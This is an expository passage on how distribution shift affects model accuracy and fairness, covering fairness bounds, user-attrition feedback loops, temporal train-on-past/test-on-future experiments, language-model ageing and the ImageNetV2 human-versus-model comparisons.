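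In the readmission example, a change of up to 5 points in group B's rate gives a bound of 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5 points, which equals the gap that appeared. If both groups' rates could change by 5 points, the bound would be 7 points. The gap would reach 7 points only if one rate rose and the other fell, so the bound overstates the gap when both rates move in the same direction. The bound is also looser for better models, because a good classifier has a large difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates.

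Under covariate shift, the corresponding bound is

new demographic parity gap ≤ old gap + Σ √(s_g (1 − s_g) · V_g)

where s_g is the selection rate in group g. To get V_g, divide each record's new frequency by its old one and take the variance of these ratios. If a typical record becomes 20% more or less common, V_g is about 0.04. With a selection rate of 17%, each group then adds up to 7.5 points, for a total of 15. A hospital that wanted to keep the gap under 5 points would learn little from this.

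Chen, Raab and colleagues tested both bounds on 1.6 million US Census records from 2014 to 2018. Their models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the groups were women and men. Within a state, the share of high earners changed far more over the four years than any of the inputs, so they applied the label-shift bound. It overestimated the actual change in the demographic parity gap but had the right order of magnitude. Between states, the inputs differed more, and the covariate-shift bound was informative only for some thresholds. The researchers also warn that the bounds cannot simply be combined when both kinds of shift occur together.

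Equalized odds needs a different bound, since the danger there is a change in P(x | y, group). Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, let patients' records change by a limited distance while everyone's group and outcome stay fixed. In the simplest case, no record can move further than δ, so only patients within δ of the model's decision boundary can gain or lose a flag. For the gap in sensitivity, this gives

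new gap ≤ old gap + (share of all patients within δ of the boundary) / (share of all patients who are readmitted members of the smaller group)

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 discharges, including 90 readmitted patients from group A and 20 from group B, and 10 patients lie within δ of the boundary. In the worst case, all 10 are readmitted patients from group B, and the gap could move by 10/20, or 50 percentage points. If group B also had 90 readmitted patients, the limit would be 10/90, or about 11 points. Ehyaei and colleagues conclude that fairness is much harder to certify when the minority is small. A tighter version of the bound counts the patients near the boundary separately for each group, which lowers the limit if few of them belong to group B. Both versions require choosing δ without knowing how far future records will move.

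### Changing proportions and fairness as stability

Sub-population shift is a simpler case in which only the groups' shares of the population change. Each group keeps its sensitivity, selection rate, PPV and calibration, so the gaps between groups stay the same and only the overall figures change.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, build a definition of fairness on these overall figures. In their example, a model gives a positive prediction to 80% of one group and 40% of another. If the second group makes up a share p of the population, the overall selection rate is

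0.8 − 0.4p

As that group grows from 10% to 30% of the population, the overall selection rate falls from 76% to 68%. The size of this slope, 0.4, is the demographic parity gap. A model therefore satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall selection rate stays constant as the mix of groups changes. It has equal true-positive rates exactly when its overall sensitivity stays constant as the groups' shares of the positive cases change. On this view, a model is fair if its behaviour is stable under a specified kind of population change.

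Taturyan and colleagues add to these familiar criteria a requirement that the overall rate stay close to a chosen target t. They limit the average of (rate − t)² over many possible values of p, which restricts both the slope and the level. To meet the limit, they train models on differently weighted versions of the data and mix their predictions. In one experiment, they trained on census data from California and tested on 11 other states with different racial compositions. Their method kept the selection rate closer to the target than competing methods did in every state. The rate still varied somewhat because the states differ in more than their racial composition. On another income dataset, their method lost more accuracy than its competitors when held to demographic parity.

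The proposal has the same weaknesses as the criteria it restates. If the growing group has a higher risk of readmission, a hospital would want to flag more patients overall, but a constant selection rate would prevent that. The version based on sensitivity avoids this problem. Neither version protects against changes within a group, such as a new diagnostic test.

A change in group proportions alone does not alter a fixed model's error within each group, but retraining can, because the new model adapts to the new proportions. For example, the earlier model predicts one constant for everybody, with an average outcome of 0 in group A and 1 in group B. If group B shrinks from 10% of the data to 5%, the best constant falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Group B's squared error rises from 0.81 to 0.90, but the overall average falls from 0.09 to 0.05 because fewer people have the larger error.

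### Feedback from users who leave

In that example the group shrank for outside reasons. In the feedback loop that Hashimoto and colleagues describe, the group shrinks because the model serves it badly. Let n_k(t) be the expected number of users from group k in round t, R_k(t) their average error, and b_k the number of newcomers per round. Then

n_k(t + 1) = n_k(t) · ν(R_k(t)) + b_k

The function ν gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as their error rises. Group k's share of the next training set is n_k(t + 1) divided by the total for all groups. The company trains a new model on that data by minimising average error, and that model's errors determine what fraction of each group leaves next.

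Suppose K groups start with equal numbers and equal errors. Whether this balance lasts depends on what happens to a small surplus in one group. Rearranged, Hashimoto and colleagues' condition for instability is

ν(R) + |ν′(R)| · ρ / K > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which the surplus grows each round. The slope of the retention function is ν′, so |ν′(R)| measures how readily users leave when their error rises. The number ρ measures the conflict between groups, meaning how much the errors change when the training data shifts towards one group.

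In their example with outcomes of −1 and 1, the retention rate is e^(−error). A prediction of 0 gives each group a squared error of 1, so ν and |ν′| are both 0.37, and ρ is 4. The factor is 0.37 + 0.37 × 4/2 = 1.10, so any surplus initially grows by about 10% per round. As the prediction drifts, the shrinking group's error rises from 1 towards 4, while the overall average falls from 1 towards 0. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy in this model can improve while the minority shrinks and its accuracy declines.

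The formula also gives two situations in which the balance holds. If one model can serve both groups without compromise, ρ is zero and any surplus fades. Rapid turnover can also make a surplus fade, because newcomers arrive in equal numbers from each group and make up most of the next training set. With a retention rate of e^(−2 × error), for example, only 14% of users stay each round and the factor is 0.68.

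In Hashimoto and colleagues' simulated classification task, each group gained 1,000 newcomers per round, and the retention rate equalled the model's accuracy. One decision boundary was accurate for both groups, but the best boundary for either group alone was no better than chance for the other. Under ordinary training, the minority's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. Their label-free version of Group DRO kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%.

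Hashimoto and colleagues also ran a user study of text autocompletion. They trained ten systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, varying the proportion of each dialect and the training method. For each of a thousand survey responses, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, retyped ten tweets in one dialect with one of the systems, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers then fed these answers into the update equation. In the resulting simulation, the robust method raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%, with slightly worse results for Standard American English.

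This is evidence that training choices affect how satisfied people are, but nobody in the study left a service and no company retrained a model on those who remained. The workers also typed in an assigned dialect, whether or not it was their own. Their comments suggested that they cared more about how well slang was completed than about common words, so the training error was an imperfect predictor of whether they would stay.

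The model has other simplifications. Newcomers arrive at a constant rate, although a service with a poor reputation in one community might attract fewer of them. Users respond only to their own group's current average error, and the same retention function applies to every group, although some people have no alternative service. Each group's distribution also stays fixed, which excludes concept shift. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their robust method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the high-error groups it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

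*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this process a sampling feedback loop and extends it to admissions, where members of a group with low admission rates may stop applying and the group may eventually disappear from the applicant pool.

A hospital's response to a risk score can distort the data in another way. Suppose patients with a certain record have a 40% risk of readmission, and a call from a nurse lowers it to 20%. A model retrained on the patients who were called will estimate their risk at 20%. If nurses call only patients with a predicted risk above 25%, the calls will stop and the risk will return to 40%. If nurses reach most patients in group A but few in group B, a model that cannot distinguish the groups will also underestimate group B's risk even while the calls continue. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an outcome feedback loop and cautions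 that feedback effects may appear only after a model has been in use for some time.

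## Experiments that train on the past and test on the future

Researchers need data to measure how often the changes identified in theory occur and how much they lower a model's accuracy. Those who have old, dated records can do this without waiting years. They can use a time split, training the model on earlier records and checking its predictions against the known outcomes in later ones.

### Fixed splits, rolling streams and accuracy matrices

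Let A(t, τ) be the accuracy of a model trained on data from period t and tested on data from period τ. With several periods, these accuracies form a matrix. The hospital's readmission model might give this one (the figures are invented):

| Trained on | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 90% | 81% | 72% | 60% |
| 2021 | 86% | 85% | 78% | 69% |
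| 2022 | 80% | 82% | 80% | 72% |
| 2023 | 74% | 78% | 78% | 75% |

Cells on the diagonal use training and test records from the same year. Cells to the right of it show how each model does on later years.

A single fixed split uses only one row. If the hospital trains on 2020, accuracy on the three later years averages 71%, a loss of 19 points. If it trains on 2022, the loss is 8 points. A rolling stream trains a new model every year and tests each one on the next year or the next few. Testing one year ahead gives scores of 81%, 78% and 72%, which are closer to what a hospital that retrains every year would see.

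*Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) recommends filling in the whole matrix of training and test periods, because results vary so much between periods that a single pair can mislead. It also recommends tuning the model on data from the training year, since a developer in 2020 has no records from 2021. Studies differ in what a row of the matrix represents, with some training each model on one period alone and others on everything up to that period.

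### Wild-Time and the failure of specialised methods

The best-known collection of such tests, Wild-Time by Yao and colleagues, has five datasets and six tasks. The table gives the results of ordinary training (ERM) with a fixed split. Scores are accuracies, except for predicting hospital deaths, which is scored by AUC.

| Task | Data from | Training period | Later period | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
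| Sex of pupils in US yearbook photos | 1930–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% | 18.5 |
| Land use in satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% | 4.0 |
| Hospital readmission within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.9% | 72.9% | 18.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% | 9.0 |
| Subject of an arXiv paper, from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% | 7.8 |

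Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, but the losses in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the score in the training period. Wild-Time includes only datasets on which performance dropped substantially between the two periods, so neither figure estimates a typical decline. The collection shows that gradual change can cause large losses in quite different fields, but not how common such losses are.

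Yao and colleagues then compared 13 training methods, including ERM. Some update a model period by period while trying to preserve what it learned earlier. Others look for patterns that hold in every period, learn from images without labels, or average the parameters from several points in training. No method beat ERM on all six tasks, and ERM performed best on satellite images.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to parameters that mattered for earlier data, had the best scores for readmission (66.4%) and arXiv papers (50.4%), but it scored 10 points below ERM on satellite images and 11 points below on hospital deaths. A version of Group DRO treated overlapping windows of time as groups and trained the model to do well on the worst window. It beat ERM on hospital deaths but scored below it on the other five tasks. This fits the theory, since Group DRO protects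 against new mixtures of past periods but not against a period unlike any of them. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since ERM's score for hospital deaths had a standard deviation of 9 points over three runs.

Later work tried to forecast the model itself. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, started from a series of models trained on successive periods. One approach averages their parameters. Another continues the recent trend:

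θ_future = θ_now + α · (θ_now − θ_before) / Δt

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, Δt for the time between the last two models and α for the size of the step. On news, academic papers, satellite images and yearbook photos, no method consistently beat simply using the latest model. The best value of α was sometimes negative, so a step back towards the older model would have worked better than a step forward. Slightly shrinking all the latest model's parameters was the only method that never made performance noticeably worse.

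### Whether models age without drift

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger set of rolling tests. Their 32 datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the closing prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They paired each dataset with four types of model (ridge regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network), making 128 pairs.

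For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random date t₀, trained a model on the year before it and tested the model dT days later. The result was a relative error, in which a value of 2 means that the mean squared error (MSE) has doubled:

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of the pairs. Some models got worse gradually, and others failed abruptly after a long period of good performance. In some cases the median error stayed low while the spread between good and bad outcomes grew. The 91% figure is less informative than it looks, because the paper sets no threshold for how large a rise in error counts as degradation. The pairs are also far from independent, since 26 of the 32 datasets cover airports or stocks.

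Vela and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that models "age", a process that drift in the data can trigger but cannot fully explain. They reason that they had excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the target (the quantity to predict), and that random deployment dates should minimise the influence of drift over the whole timeline.

Neither precaution removes gradual drift. Suppose the target is y = b·x + noise, and the slope b grows by c every year. A model trained at t₀ learns the slope of that time. After dT years, its expected squared error is

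σ² + c² · dT² · E[x²]

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The date t₀ does not appear in this formula, so averaging over random dates leaves the effect of drift intact. If σ² is 1 and c² · E[x²] is 0.25, the error doubles in two years. Screening the target may not reveal the change either. If x averages zero, y averages zero throughout, although the relation between them is changing. This is concept shift.

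A deployed model is a fixed function, so its expected error can change only if the data differ from those it was first tested on. The difference need not come from a lasting trend. Tomorrow's weather resembles today's, so a test right after training can be unusually easy, and the error will then rise for a while before levelling off. But many of the datasets did have trends. Vela and colleagues describe the data behind their examples of sudden failure as showing "very moderate and predictable growth", and growth is a distribution shift. Growth is a serious problem for a random forest, which averages the outcomes in its training records and so cannot predict a price higher than any in those records.

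The experiments do support a narrower conclusion, that the amount of drift does not determine how much a model's accuracy falls. On the same weather data, the neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, while ridge regression stayed accurate. A neural network trained on only three months of weather also had errors that rose and fell with the seasons, and they peaked higher than those of a network trained on a full year. An alarm that responds only to changes in the data can therefore go off while a model is still working well, which is a problem for the drift detectors described later.

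When Vela and colleagues refitted a model of patients' waiting times on successive three-month windows of data, the weights on age and gender changed in size and even in sign. A hospital that checked these weights for fairness could reach the opposite conclusion a few months later. The experiment did not measure errors by group, so it does not show whether errors grew for any group.

### Which models lose the most

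Some model designs may hold up better over time than others. Holzinger and Colletti compared designs on yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023 and arXiv papers from 2000 to 2025. They trained each model on all the data up to a cutoff, tested it on every period and repeated this for every cutoff. A model's performance loss is its average score on the cutoff period minus its average score on later periods, with the sign reversed when the score measures error.

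Holzinger and Colletti were especially interested in pretrained encoders, which are networks that another organisation has trained on large collections of images or text. They froze these networks and trained only a small final layer on top.

| Task and measure | Model | Cutoff period | Later periods | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, accuracy | Large convolutional network, trained from scratch | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 |
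| Portraits, accuracy | ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 |
| Reviews, squared error (lower is better) | Medium recurrent network | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 |
| Reviews, squared error (lower is better) | Small transformer | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 |
| Reviews, squared error (lower is better) | DeBERTa-v3, frozen | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 |
| Papers, AUC | Large convolutional network | 97.9% | 95.2% | 2.7 |
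| Papers, AUC | ModernBERT, frozen | 97.4% | 94.9% | 2.5 |
| Papers, AUC | DeBERTa-v3, frozen | 92.6% | 86.1% | 6.5 |

On portraits, convolutional networks lost about 14 points and frozen encoders lost 8 to 10. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the larger drop to small details that convolutional networks pick up, which separate boys from girls very well in one period but are the first to stop doing so as fashions change. They conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust after deployment.

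A hospital choosing a model should read that conclusion with care, because a model that loses little accuracy over time can still perform poorly. The large convolutional network lost more accuracy than any frozen encoder but was still the most accurate model on later portraits, 8 points ahead of the best encoder. The small transformer likewise had the lowest error on later reviews. Weak models can also lose less because their accuracy is low to begin with. The smallest multilayer perceptron, a network with no built-in notion of where pixels are in an image, lost only 7 points on portraits, but it was 62% accurate on later years, when guessing gives 50%.

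The advantage of frozen encoders also depends on the cutoff and the task. With a cutoff of 1944, frozen encoders lost 21.4 points on portraits, while convolutional networks lost 16.7. DeBERTa-v3 was the steadiest model on reviews and the second least steady on papers.

The text experiments are not a clean comparison of trained and pretrained models, because even the "trained" models used word representations from RoBERTa, a frozen encoder whose pretraining data included text written after most of the cutoffs. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* advises against this kind of overlap, which makes it hard to tell why performance changed. But the overlap may not help much. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) tested models on social media posts and measured how much they gained from labelled examples from the test period.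 In recognising names, the gain was 3.5% for models whose pretraining text covered that period and 3.8% for the others. If the pretraining text had solved the problem, the first group would have gained little from the labelled examples.

For tables of business or medical records, the ranking of methods also changes under temporal shift. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) used the datasets Rubachev and colleagues had assembled for time splits. Methods that predict by retrieving similar past records did significantly worse under temporal shift and fell behind tree-based models. The paper also notes that tuning is difficult because developers decide when to stop training a neural network by checking it on validation data, and they have no validation data from the future.

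### A stale model or harder data

When Holzinger and Colletti used a cutoff of 1978, every family of models did better on later portraits than on those from 1978, which does not look like ageing. Convolutional networks gained 5 points. The most likely explanation is that portraits from around 1978 were harder to classify.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argue that this problem affects the whole field. Accuracy can drop because the model is out of date or because the new data are harder for any model. The accuracy matrix can separate the two, because its diagonal shows how well a newly trained model does in each period:

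A(t, t) − A(t, τ) = [A(t, t) − A(τ, τ)] + [A(τ, τ) − A(t, τ)]

The first bracket is the part of the drop due to harder data, and the second is the part due to a stale model. In the invented hospital matrix, the 2020 model falls from 90% to 60% by 2023, while a model trained on 2023 data reaches 75% that year. So 15 points of the 30-point drop are due to harder data, and retraining could recover the other 15.

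Iovine and colleagues divide instead of subtracting. Their temporal transfer ratio is

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

with values above 1 set to 1. The stability horizon is the longest time h after training at which the ratio is still at least a chosen threshold δ:

SH(t) = max { h ≥ 0 : g(t, t + h) ≥ δ }

For the hospital's 2020 model, the calculation goes as follows:

| Test year | 2020 model | New model | Ratio |
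|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |
| 2021 | 81% | 85% | 0.95 |
| 2022 | 72% | 80% | 0.90 |
| 2023 | 60% | 75% | 0.80 |

The horizon is two years with δ = 0.9 and at least three years with δ = 0.6, though the hospital would need more data to find where the longer horizon ends. A third measure, the temporal adaptation score, is the old model's average accuracy over several later years divided by the average accuracy of new models in those years. Here it is 71% / 80%, or 89%.

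Iovine and colleagues applied these measures to Wild-Time's satellite images, with δ = 0.6 and a window of six years:

| Method | Same year | Later years | Adaptation score | Stability horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (one model, updated every year) | 32.5% | 27.1% | 75.9% | 5.1 years |
| Synaptic intelligence (updates that protect important parameters) | 30.8% | 26.8% | 80.1% | 4.8 years |
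| Ordinary training (ERM) | 31.9% | 25.7% | 74.6% | 4.5 years |
| MoCo (contrastive learning with a streaming classifier) | 32.8% | 21.3% | 63.4% | 2.9 years |

MoCo had the highest accuracy in the year of training but one of the shortest horizons, so anyone choosing a model by testing on current data alone would have picked one that goes out of date quickly.

The horizons depend on a lenient threshold of 0.6, which counts a model as stable even if it has lost 40% of the accuracy that a new model would have. Fine-tuning's average score was 76%, so its horizon at δ = 0.9 would be much shorter. However, four of the ten fine-tuned models reached the window's six-year maximum and might have lasted longer.

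These figures also suggest that accuracy on satellite images fell because the models were out of date, not because the later images were harder to classify. ERM's accuracy on later years was 81% of its same-year accuracy, but only about 75% of what new models achieved in those later years. The new models must therefore have done somewhat better in their own years than the earlier ones had in theirs, perhaps because they had more training images.

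Yearbook portraits are different because they became harder to classify after about 1970. Around then, MoCo's accuracy was 99% in the year of training and 77% on later years. Its adaptation score of about 90% implies that new models in those later years averaged about 86%, so roughly 13 of the 22 points lost were due to harder portraits and 9 to a stale model. Yao and colleagues split the yearbook data at 1970, so much of the largest loss in their table may have little to do with the age of the model.

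The ratio can hide a decline in accuracy for an underrepresented group. If a model's accuracy in group B falls from 80% to 60% and a new model also reaches only 60%, the ratio is 1 and the old model appears perfectly stable. Yet the new model may do badly only because it was trained on few recent records from group B. A hospital would need to look at both the ratio and the accuracy itself, separately for each group.

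### Language models

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, made the same comparison for language models. From three large collections of web text, they trained a separate small model (411 million parameters) on each year and tested it on every year. For each pair of years they calculated the excess loss,

L(t, τ) − L(τ, τ)

where L measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Subtracting the loss of a model trained on the test year removes the effect of years that are harder for everyone.

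Excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the training year and the test year. It was larger when a model was trained on an earlier year and tested on a later one, as is always the case in deployment, than when the order was reversed. This may be because later pages still discuss earlier events. Some of the shift came from changes in data collection rather than in the world or in language. The sharpest change was in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, began to include many more websites.

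For models that have already been trained, whether accuracy falls over time depends on the task. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on questions sorted by date. On later questions, the models were less accurate at predicting which papers a scientific article cites but more accurate at answering questions about the news. The news questions date from 2007 to 2020, long before GPT-5.6, so the rise reflects differences between the questions rather than the model's age. Nobody can tell whether a drop in accuracy comes from an outdated model or harder questions without a GPT-5.6 newly trained for each year, and no such models exist.

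Models show clearer signs of ageing on questions about facts. *TiEBe* (2025) asked models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, about notable events around the world. Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for those from 2023 to 2025, the period in which the models' training data ended. Most of the models also refused to answer more often.

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) introduces Daily Oracle, a test that turns each day's news into forecasting questions for a model. Between January 2020 and December 2024, accuracy fell by an average of 22% on true-or-false questions and 11% on multiple-choice questions. The decline began before the models' training data ended and became steeper around that date. One possible reason is that the web contains less about recent events than about older ones, which people have had years to write about.

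*Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions that a language model had generated from arXiv papers covering 26 months, and found no decline in performance after the models' training data ended. It also used a language model to reword programming problems and Wikipedia questions on which other researchers had reported a decline. With the solutions unchanged, the decline disappeared. This suggests that some of the reported decline arose because models had memorised older questions in their original wording, which made their scores on those questions too high.

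The date of a test result matters when choosing a model. Thomas and colleagues tried to predict the next year's scores for 19 open models on 12 datasets. Predictions based only on the latest year's score had an average error about a third smaller than predictions based on the average of all past years, the kind of average most benchmarks report.

### Continued training and access to search

A language model's owner can continue training it on newer text, which takes much less computation than starting again. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, simulated this by training a model on 114 collections of web pages, one at a time, from May 2013 to July 2024. When the model trained only on new pages, it got much worse at predicting old ones. Mixing in older pages largely prevented this. The updated model then nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years,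 while using 2.6 times less computation.

The best mixture depended on the subject. Old pages helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a stable programming library, but hurt on PyTorch, which changes quickly. A hospital faces the same tradeoff when it decides how many years of old records to keep.

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters further on educational web pages collected after each model's original training data ended. They scored the models on Daily Oracle with macro-F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, gives every answer category equal weight and runs from 0 to 1. Five of the six models improved on questions about events after the original cutoff. The average gain was 0.043 and the largest was 0.09, and the advantage over the original models grew for more recent events.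 Average accuracy on 13 tests of general ability changed by no more than 0.01.

Scores on older events also rose, by 0.027 on average. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to repeated material, because 60% to 70% of the web addresses in the new collections had appeared in earlier ones. The updates therefore included much old material that no one had deliberately added.

These averages conceal many individual losses. In the model that improved most, the update corrected 25.3% of the answers to true-or-false questions about new events and spoiled 13.1%, a net gain of 12.2 points. Across 191 combinations of models and settings, the relation was approximately

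share of answers lost = 0.60 × share of answers gained + 0.025

so each additional correct answer cost about 0.6 of an old one. No setting produced large gains with almost no losses. Whether the losses from updating a prediction model fall mostly on particular groups is a question for the experiments on fairness after an update.

Recent examples also help when a model learns a specific task. Thomas and colleagues trained an open model to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities, with a fixed number of labelled examples. Taking all of them from the latest year instead of spreading them over all past years raised accuracy on the following year's data by 2.6 points on average.

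Search is another remedy, since a model that can look up recent news does not have to remember it. Dai and colleagues gave models relevant articles from an archive of 1.2 million. More recent articles could raise accuracy, but performance still declined over time. The test was hard because the questions asked for forecasts and the articles supplied background rather than the outcome. The archive also covered only five news outlets. A model that searches the live web for events that have already happened could do considerably better.

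## Experiments that compare people and models on changed images

When a model's accuracy drops on newer images, researchers can check whether the model is out of date or the images are harder by training a new model or by testing people on the same images. If people label the new images as accurately as the old ones, the images still contain enough information for a correct answer, and the model isn't using it. Around 2020, such experiments led to the claim that models fail on changes people handle easily. Later studies found that part of the original drop in model accuracy was an artefact, and newer models then did better than people on some of the hardest tests.

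### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For years, researchers compared image models by their accuracy on its 50,000 validation images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the original procedure to build a second test set of 10,000 images, ImageNetV2. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period. They then asked at least ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers per photograph whether it showed the intended class. The share who said yes is the photograph's selection frequency. For each class, the researchers drew ten photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original validation images.

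Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and their accuracies lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A slope above 1 means that the more accurate models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test set. If the drop came from developers tuning their models to the old test set, the most recent models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have contributed about the same amount to every model's drop.

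Their preferred explanation is that the new images are slightly harder. To illustrate how this could produce a regular pattern, they give each model a skill s and assume that the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A model's accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If only the average difficulty rises, the value in the outer brackets falls by the same amount for every model. A fall of 0.35, for example, takes one model from 80% to 69% and a weaker one from 60% to 46%.

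Recht and colleagues also drew two other test sets from the same pool of photographs, using stricter rules:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked the labels in all three sets by hand. The choice of rule alone moved accuracy by 14 points.

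### Five people take the same test

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would also find the new images harder. The five participants were all co-authors. Because one photograph may show a desk, a screen and a coffee mug, each with its own class, they used multi-label scoring, which counts any valid answer as correct. To prepare for this, three of the five first reviewed 182,597 predictions by 72 models and marked each as right or wrong.

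After a six-month break, all five labellers trained on other ImageNet images and wrote a guide to classes that are easy to confuse. They then labelled 1,000 images from each test set, shuffled together. They could look at 100 examples of every class, and they spent a median of 26 seconds per image.

| | Original images | ImageNetV2 | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
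| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |

All 72 models lost between 5 and 8 points. The people's high starting accuracy doesn't explain the contrast, since FixRes started at about the same level as Person D. Their earlier work on the images doesn't explain it either, because D and E had not taken part in it. However, the five people were specialists who had practised for weeks, so the sample is small and not typical. With 1,000 images per set, the margin of error on each person's loss is also about two points, so the experiment can't rule out a small loss.

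People and models had trouble with different images. All five people mislabeled the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models mislabeled the same 27, 19 of them showing objects. On objects alone, the best person scored above 99% on both test sets, while the best model scored 95% on one and 89% on the other.

### Effective robustness

A small loss is not always a sign of a good model, as the frozen encoders tested on yearbook portraits showed. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used the regular relation between old and new accuracy to deal with this problem. They define a model's effective robustness as

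ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed one. The function β gives the accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy usually reach on the changed test. Taori and colleagues fitted it to 78 models trained on ImageNet without special measures. If we use Recht and colleagues' line as a rough β, a model that scores 80% on the original images should score 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If it scores 71% instead, its effective robustness is 2.4 percentage points.

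A training method can raise effective robustness (ρ) and still do harm if it lowers both acc₁ and acc₂ but lowers acc₁ by more. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much the method changes acc₂. The two measures differed for adversarial training, which prepares a model for tiny worst-case changes to pixels. On one test of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the training reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on those frames by an average of 8.5 points.

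Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or simulated fog, was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones, such as newly collected photographs. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always help. Models trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, but one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.2. Both figures are far too small to offset a drop of more than 10 points.

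### How much of the drop was real

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) uses two piles of coins to explain a flaw in how selection frequencies were matched. Coins in the first pile always land heads, and coins in the second are fair. To match the first pile, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand passes, but it is still fair, so it doesn't match the first pile.

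A selection frequency based on ten workers is similarly noisy. The Flickr candidates included many unclear photographs, and some of these scored well by luck. ImageNet's images had already been filtered, so a high score was less likely to be luck. When Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 new workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. ImageNetV2 was therefore harder than its makers had intended. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five workers' answers per image, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise was the cause. After they corrected for this bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop remained unexplained.

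The scoring method also affects the measured gap between the original ImageNet test set and the newer ImageNetV2. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, cite estimates that 34.4% of ImageNetV2 images have several valid labels, compared with 30.0% of images in the original test set. Accepting only one label therefore penalises models more often on the new set. When the researchers let each of 315 models give as many answers as an image had valid labels, the gap shrank substantially.

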